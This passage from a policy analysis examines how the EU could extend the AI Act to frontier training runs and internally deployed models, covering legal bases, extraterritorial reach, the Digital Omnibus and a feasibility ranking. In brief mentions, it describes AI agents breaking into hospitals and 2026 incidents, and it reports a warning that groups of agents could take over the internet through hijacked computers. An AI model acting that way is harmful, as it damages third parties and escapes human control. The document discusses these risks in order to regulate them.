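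Article 13, which protects scientific freedom, could matter more. Filing a short notice hardly constrains research, but a licensing requirement lets an official forbid an experiment. Directive 2010/63 already requires prior authorisation for animal studies, which suggests that such a requirement is compatible with that freedom when the experiment itself may cause harm. To stay within that justification, the AI Office would have to judge only safety and security, not the value of the research. Strict time limits, written reasons and quick access to a court would also help. Even then, a public laboratory that trained a very large model could bring a strong case.

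Reporting raises the narrower issue of confidentiality, because a report on Osprey could contain trade secrets and unpublished research results. The lesson of 2014 is that the law itself should state who may read a report, for what purpose, and how long the AI Office may keep it.

### The limit for national security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Larkfield trained a model only for the French armed forces, requiring an EU licence for the run would almost certainly intrude on France's responsibility for its national security.

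A model's potential to threaten security does not by itself bar the EU from regulating it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), the Court held that EU law can govern what private telecoms companies do even when a government requires them to do it for national security. It had reasoned similarly in *Data Retention*, stressing that the directive regulated companies and not the police. A duty on developers to secure and report on their models would likewise regulate companies.

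The Act's national-security exclusion is harder to apply to models with several uses. A company might let its engineers use a model while an intelligence agency tests the same model for spying. The word "exclusively" in the exclusion suggests that the commercial use stays under the Act, but a government could refuse to let the AI Office see anything about the agency's work. An amendment would therefore need separate, protected reporting for that work. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, so if the new duties applied to models not yet built into a system, legislators would have to extend the exclusion expressly to cover them.

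### Article 352 as a fallback

If Article 114 cannot support a duty, the EU can turn to Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. That article allows measures necessary to achieve one of the treaties' objectives when no other article provides the power. The Parliament must consent, and no government in the Council can vote against the measure.

The United Kingdom wanted the EU to use the predecessor of Article 352 as the legal basis for ENISA. It had no objection to the agency's work, but as Out-Law News explains, that basis would have required unanimity and reduced the Parliament's role to consultation. The Court rejected the argument because the internal-market basis was sufficient. The ruling also shows that legislators cannot choose Article 352 just to be safe, since they may use it only if Article 114 is insufficient.

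Article 352 requires unanimity, which would be a serious obstacle. One government that wanted to attract AI companies could block the extensions, whereas 15 of the 27 governments can normally pass a law under Article 114 if they represent 65% of the EU's population. Germany's government may vote for an Article 352 proposal only after its parliament has passed a law approving it.

As a practical compromise, the EU could add notification and reporting duties to the AI Act under Article 114 and propose a separate regulation under Article 352 requiring licences for models that developers never sell. If a government vetoed the separate regulation, or the Court annulled it, the notification and reporting duties would remain in force.

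### Companies that train abroad

Most frontier training takes place outside Europe, so an EU duty will achieve little if it applies only within the EU. Ferri (2025) sees the EU's digital laws as an attempt to regulate globally by imposing strict obligations on foreign companies that operate in the internal market. Whether the EU may impose such a duty depends on how closely the duty is connected with Europe.

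The most useful case is *Air Transport Association of America* (C-366/10). The EU required airlines, starting in 2012, to hold permits for the emissions of the whole journey on any flight that took off from or landed at its airports. American airlines objected that this regulated their conduct over the ocean and the United States. In 2011 the Court upheld the scheme because the airlines had chosen to use European airports, and the EU could make that commercial activity conditional on rules that took account of events elsewhere.

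By analogy, the EU could make the sale of Larkfield's model, Heron, conditional on how Larkfield trained it in California. This would extend existing law only modestly, because the Act already requires documentation of training wherever it took place. If Larkfield refused to notify the AI Office before training, the EU could exclude the finished model from its market without claiming authority over the Californian data centre.

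The analogy is less close for Osprey. The EU counted emissions from the same flights that landed in Europe, whereas Osprey is a separate model from Heron, which Larkfield sells there. To justify a condition of sale, the EU would have to explain why Osprey should affect Heron's access to the market. The explanation is reasonable if Osprey helps to build, test or monitor Heron, because Osprey's faults could then pass to Heron. It also has some force if the two models share staff and security systems, but it is weak if they share only an owner.

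Legislators could still tie a company-wide duty to sales in the EU. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024/1760), which rests partly on Article 114, does this for human rights and the environment. As adopted in 2024, it covered foreign companies with more than €450 million in EU turnover and required them to address harm in their operations worldwide. Legislators have since raised the threshold, which shows the resistance such a rule can meet. The Court has not ruled on whether the directive's reach is lawful.

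A company-wide reporting clause in the AI Act could work the same way. To keep the connection with the market credible, it could require full reports only for models that contribute to products sold in Europe, and a short notice for the rest.

*Intel* (C-413/14 P) offers a basis for extending the Act further, to developers that sell nothing in the EU. The Commission had fined Intel over rebates and payments to computer manufacturers, including arrangements with the Chinese company Lenovo. In 2017 the Court confirmed that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and that probable effects can be enough.

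An AI agent that broke into European hospitals from a server in California would have such an effect, but an ordinary training run would not, since most runs harm nobody and no one can predict which will. *Intel* also concerned the treaty's competition rules, not the limits of Article 114. The judgment could support a duty to report incidents that reach Europe, but it is a weak basis for requiring every foreign developer to give notice or seek a licence before training.

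Enforcement would be difficult in any case. The EU can fine a company that has customers or assets in Europe, or exclude its products from the market. It has little power over a developer with neither, so supervising its training would require an agreement with the government of the country where it operates.

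## Prospects after the Digital Omnibus and in the digital fitness check

Even an extension with a sound legal basis needs political support from the Commission, the Parliament and most governments. Since 2025 all three have focused on simplifying EU law, which makes new duties for AI developers harder to pass. However, legislators added one new prohibition to the Digital Omnibus.

### The turn to simplification

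In February 2025 the Commission began to propose omnibuses, laws that amend several older ones at once, mostly to reduce paperwork for companies. In the same month it announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. By the autumn six omnibuses were under way. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the savings at €8 billion in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Copenhagen Competitiveness Summit* and urged the Parliament and the Council to hurry, because they had not yet agreed on any of the six. In the Commission's overview report for 2025, she described a new institutional culture that "prioritises improving existing rules over creating new ones".

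The think tank cep's *EU Digital Fitness Check* describes the same change, with people in Brussels moving by late 2025 from asking what the EU should regulate to asking whether its existing digital laws worked together.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of its seventh simplification package. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) justified the proposal on the grounds that companies could not prepare properly for the high-risk rules, because technical standards were late and many governments had not yet appointed supervisors. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It carried out no impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. It could hardly propose extending the Act to training or internal use without an impact assessment.

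The change in the final law that mattered most to companies was the delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law did not change the duties for models with systemic risk.

### How a simplification law gained a new ban

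The Commission's proposal contained no new prohibition. During the Council's negotiations, Spain suggested banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper from March, collects 21 governments' comments on the draft. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported Spain's aim, although Belgium did not want it to delay the law and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing rules. Finland opposed adding prohibitions because slower negotiations would leave companies too little notice before the high-risk rules began in August.

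The governments' general comments also dealt with deadlines, guidance and national supervision. None of them asked for duties on training runs or internal deployment.

The institutions reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that included the ban. On 16 June the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a Council of the European Union note on that vote, reports that two right-wing groups had tabled 14 other amendments. The Parliament would have voted on them only if it had first accepted a procedural motion, and it adopted none. The note does not describe their content, but the adopted law contains no new duty for training or internal use.

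EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission proposed it and six days before the original deadline for many high-risk rules. The ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

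Supporters of an extension can cite this history as precedent for adding a new prohibition through a simplification law, even one that the Commission did not propose. The preamble justifies the ban by "technological and societal developments since the adoption" of the Act, and legislators could describe the Hugging Face intrusion in the same way.

But the ban was an easier case. Voters could picture its victims, and it only added an item to a list of prohibited practices that the Commission has to review anyway. A duty covering Osprey, the model that Larkfield never releases, would require changes to the Act's definitions and statement of purpose. The ban was also part of a law that most governments urgently wanted. A similar opportunity could arise in 2027 if standards are late again and companies ask for a further delay, but so could an attempt to weaken the chapter on models.

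Legislators also revised the Commission's cuts. The Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a task for itself and national governments, but the final law keeps a weaker version of the duty for companies.

### What the digital fitness check can lead to

The Commission launched the digital fitness check on the same day as the Digital Omnibus. Agence Europe's *European Commission seeking views* reports that the Commission asked companies and others to identify conflicts between EU laws, particularly on data, online services and cybersecurity. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check*, the Commission wanted to know the combined effect of digital rules on people, businesses and authorities, and would then study how the laws interact.

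A review with that mandate is more likely to find duplicated reports than missing ones. The industry submissions push further in that direction. CCIA Europe's *Response to the European Commission’s Digital Fitness Check Consultation* (2026), for example, calls for simplification beyond the Digital Omnibus. But the Commission is also examining whether digital laws are effective, so it could ask whether release-based duties miss important risks.

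The Commission appears to have published no results by early December 2026. Virkkunen's second annual progress report, which covers August 2025 to July 2026, is the best recent indication of its plans. The Commission's 4 November notice about the report, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, includes her promise to continue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law. It mentions a help desk for the AI Act and enforcement of other digital laws, but neither the summer's incidents nor any extension of the Act. The reporting period ended two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which may partly explain these omissions.

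A fitness check only evaluates existing law; the Commission then decides whether to propose changes. The European Commission's *Simplification and implementation* describes a yearly cycle in which commissioners report on their laws, discuss the reports with the Parliament and the Council, and prepare measures for the next year's work programme. If the fitness check's results came in 2027, the 2028 programme would be a natural place for a proposal.

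A separate fitness check, on consumer law, recently led to proposals for new duties. The Commission completed it in 2024 and found that the main directives were sound in principle but had not kept up with manipulative website design and influencer marketing. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act alongside a simplification directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the Act as containing nearly twenty new obligations. A reporting duty for frontier developers would probably also need to be paired with a simplification measure, such as the single platform for incident reports that CCIA Europe wants.

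In that example, about two years passed between the results and the proposal, and the Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. The digital fitness check is therefore a slow route to an extension. For supporters of an extension, its main importance may be in avoiding a finding that the duties on models are too burdensome, which would make an extension much harder to propose.

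### Who decides, and how long it takes

The Commission has other options, some of which need no new law. The time estimates below are based on past cases and on deadlines in the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Route | Who decides | Likely time | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | The Commission | Months | Confirmation that the Act covers some internal use, and a narrow reading of the research exemptions |
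| Revised Code of Practice | Independent experts draft it, the AI Office and member states assess it, and companies choose whether to sign | About nine months, as for the first Code | Safety plans before training and earlier reports on internal use |
| Delegated act under Article 51 | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Some months to draft, then three to six for objections | A different compute threshold |
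| Article 112 reviews | The Commission | Reports due by August 2028 and August 2029 | Evidence for an amendment, possibly with a proposal attached |
| Amending law | The Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months to more than three years | Notification before training, reports on internal use, a waiting period |
| Separate law | As for an amending law, but with unanimous governments under Article 352 | Probably several years | Licensing |

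Guidelines are the fastest route, though they cannot create a duty. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission promised to work "with priority" on guidance about the research exemptions in Article 2(6) and 2(8). Its examples were medicines and medical devices, so the guidance might barely address frontier models. But the Commission could also use it to explain when use by staff ends the testing exemption, or to endorse Andrš and Pistillo's view that the Act already covers some models a company never sells.

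The AI Office can also influence how companies apply the Code without rewriting it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, at a taskforce meeting on 17 July, the Office told signatories they could invoke "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. A company might use such a clause to justify deploying a riskier model because its competitors had done so. The Office could give similar advice on when a company should reassess a model that its own engineers use. A revision of the Code could go further and require a Model Report before extensive internal use, but signatories could refuse to sign the new version.

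The Commission could use a delegated act to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, or to adjust the indicators for identifying high-impact capabilities. It could not use one to move the deadline in Article 52 to before training, because that would change the duty itself.

Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office's powers by 2 August 2028 and the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029. Those dates are late for a fast-moving technology, but the Commission can propose an amendment earlier if it sees a need.

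Once it does, the pace depends on how much governments and the Parliament want the law. The Digital Omnibus took eight months because a deadline was approaching. A companion bill on data protection and other digital rules, which the Commission proposed on the same day, is moving much more slowly. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that governments agreed their position only on 22 October 2026 and that negotiations between the institutions had not begun a month later. The justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped for the Parliament's position in early 2027, but an adviser to Axel Voss expected it to take longer.

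If the Commission proposed an extension on 1 October 2027, it would enter into force in June 2028 at the speed of the Digital Omnibus, or in January 2031 at the speed of the original AI Act, which took 39 months. European elections are due in 2029, so a slow negotiation would continue under a new Parliament and a new Commission, either of which might drop the proposal.

### Positions in Brussels after the incidents

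In her State of the Union address in September, von der Leyen moved some way towards the supporters of stricter rules. She called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The passages Euronews summarised contain no commitment to amend the Act. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) describes a mixed response from members of the European Parliament, some of whom doubted that Europe could set the pace when most leading developers are elsewhere.

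Eleven days after the speech, the New York Times reported that she and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to increase regulation. According to Uuk's summary, they were worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting if other countries did not follow. That concern applies more to a licence or a waiting period, which could delay European developers, than to a requirement to file a short notice.

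McGrath insisted in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation". The Commission's conduct gives that claim some support, because in the autumn of 2026 it proposed new duties in both the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which would protect children online. But voters can easily understand how those two laws protect consumers and children, whereas a duty to report on Osprey would need more explanation.

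In the Parliament, Voss is an important critic of the Commission because he belongs to von der Leyen's party. He thinks the Commission works too slowly for AI and has neglected liability since the start of its term. Other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act to close gaps. Lagodinsky's support for an update still depends on how broad the research exemption turns out to be.

Unlike the other proposals, liability rules would apply only after someone had suffered harm, and they would not require Larkfield to tell the AI Office that Osprey exists. But they could cover internal models without any argument about whether those models are on the market, since a company whose server Osprey had damaged could sue Larkfield whether or not Larkfield sold the model. The threat of such claims might also lead insurers to ask about internal use. However, it could be difficult to prove which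 company's agent caused the damage, and compensation is of little use for harm too large for any developer to pay for.

No member state appears to have proposed extending the Act to training or internal deployment. Even a government that wants stronger oversight of frontier AI may not want it in the AI Act. Finland, for example, resisted new prohibitions in the Digital Omnibus, but with Norway it leads an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

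Officials are at least discussing the underlying problem. According to Uuk, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November on model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later, the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, heard a presentation of a document called the Transformative AI Strategy for Europe from one of its authors. The published meeting summary includes none of the strategy's recommendations, so the presentation is not evidence that the Commission or any government supports new duties.

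### Washington, Amodei and a global agreement

The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI because it expects such rules to hold back innovation, and President Trump has dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Virkkunen argues that the United States is moving towards protections like Europe's anyway, through court decisions and state laws. She said this at a summit where the US government argued the opposite (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She has a point about internal use, since the laws in California and New York cover it more clearly than the AI Act does.

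In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, the EU hopes that a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Trump can still veto its bills.

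A US federal law on internal deployment would help an EU extension. Most leading developers would already be writing the reports, so the extra cost in Europe would be small, and the law would answer the objection that Europe was acting alone. Until there is such a law, the Commission has to consider how the US government would react to new duties that fall mainly on American companies.

The developers no longer all take the same position. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He wanted enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not a complete stop. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei's main worry was groups of agents working together. He thought such a group could, within six to twelve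 months, take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a way to pace development.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would host outside evaluators with nearly the same access as its own risk staff, and asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Constantin objects that much of this has been law in the EU since August 2025. That is only partly right, because Article 55 does not require companies to slow down or to host evaluators in-house.

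He did not mention Europe in his post, so he was not endorsing an EU extension. But the post weakens the claim that frontier developers see every new constraint as harmful. A leading company may also benefit if its rivals slow down, which gives regulators a reason to examine any agreement between developers closely. Even with an American waiver, EU competition law could still apply to an agreement that affected European customers.

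Virkkunen is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A major advantage would be its reach, since an agreement that included the United States could cover models used only in California. Such an agreement could also provide for the shared monitoring of training runs that CFG proposed.

But negotiations could take years, and a body that only monitors AI safety would have no power to halt a training run. Governments might also use the talks as a reason to postpone European legislation. The talks and the legislation are compatible, since an EU reporting duty would give the Commission a concrete model to offer other countries. But if other governments saw the duty as aimed at their companies, they could be less willing to follow it.

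### Which proposals are most feasible

The EU will most likely add no new duties through the end of 2027 and rely on enforcing existing ones. The ranking below, from most to least feasible, is based on how many institutions must agree, how long they would need, how likely the measure would be to survive a court challenge and whether anyone with influence is asking for it. A major incident that harmed people in Europe could change the ranking and the pace of change.

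1. **Guidance on existing coverage.** The Commission can act alone, has promised guidance on the research exemptions and already reads the Act broadly. It may wait for its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, so that it does not commit itself to a reading it cannot defend in those cases.

2. **Stronger commitments in the Code of Practice.** A revision could require signatories to send safety plans to the AI Office before training and to report on internal use before release. Some companies already give outside evaluators access to internal models, so they might accept this. The difficulty is that the companies with most to hide could decline to sign.

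3. **Notification before training.** This needs a law, but only a short change to Article 52, and the cost to developers is very small. Its weakness is political. A basic notice would have done little about the incidents of 2026, so it is hard to present as a response to them.

4. **Reports on internal deployment.** The incidents support this proposal best, and developers can reuse what they write for California and New York. But legislators would have to settle the trigger, the research exemptions and the position of staff outside the EU, all of which invite long negotiations. They could adopt reporting and notification in one amendment, which would give the notice a stronger justification and the reports a list of models to cover. If companies that sell models in the EU were the only ones covered, the amendment would have a reasonable chance before the 2029 elections, provided the Commission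 proposed it by early 2028.

5. **A waiting period before training.** Nobody has drafted a detailed version for the EU, and governments that want to attract data centres would probably resist the cost of idle processors. A short delay before the first internal use of a new model would be easier to defend than a delay before every run.

6. **Licensing.** No EU institution or government appears to support it, and the legal case is weakest for the models that a developer never releases. It would also need a much larger AI Office. Without a far more serious incident or a similar move by the United States, the EU is very unlikely to adopt it before 2030.
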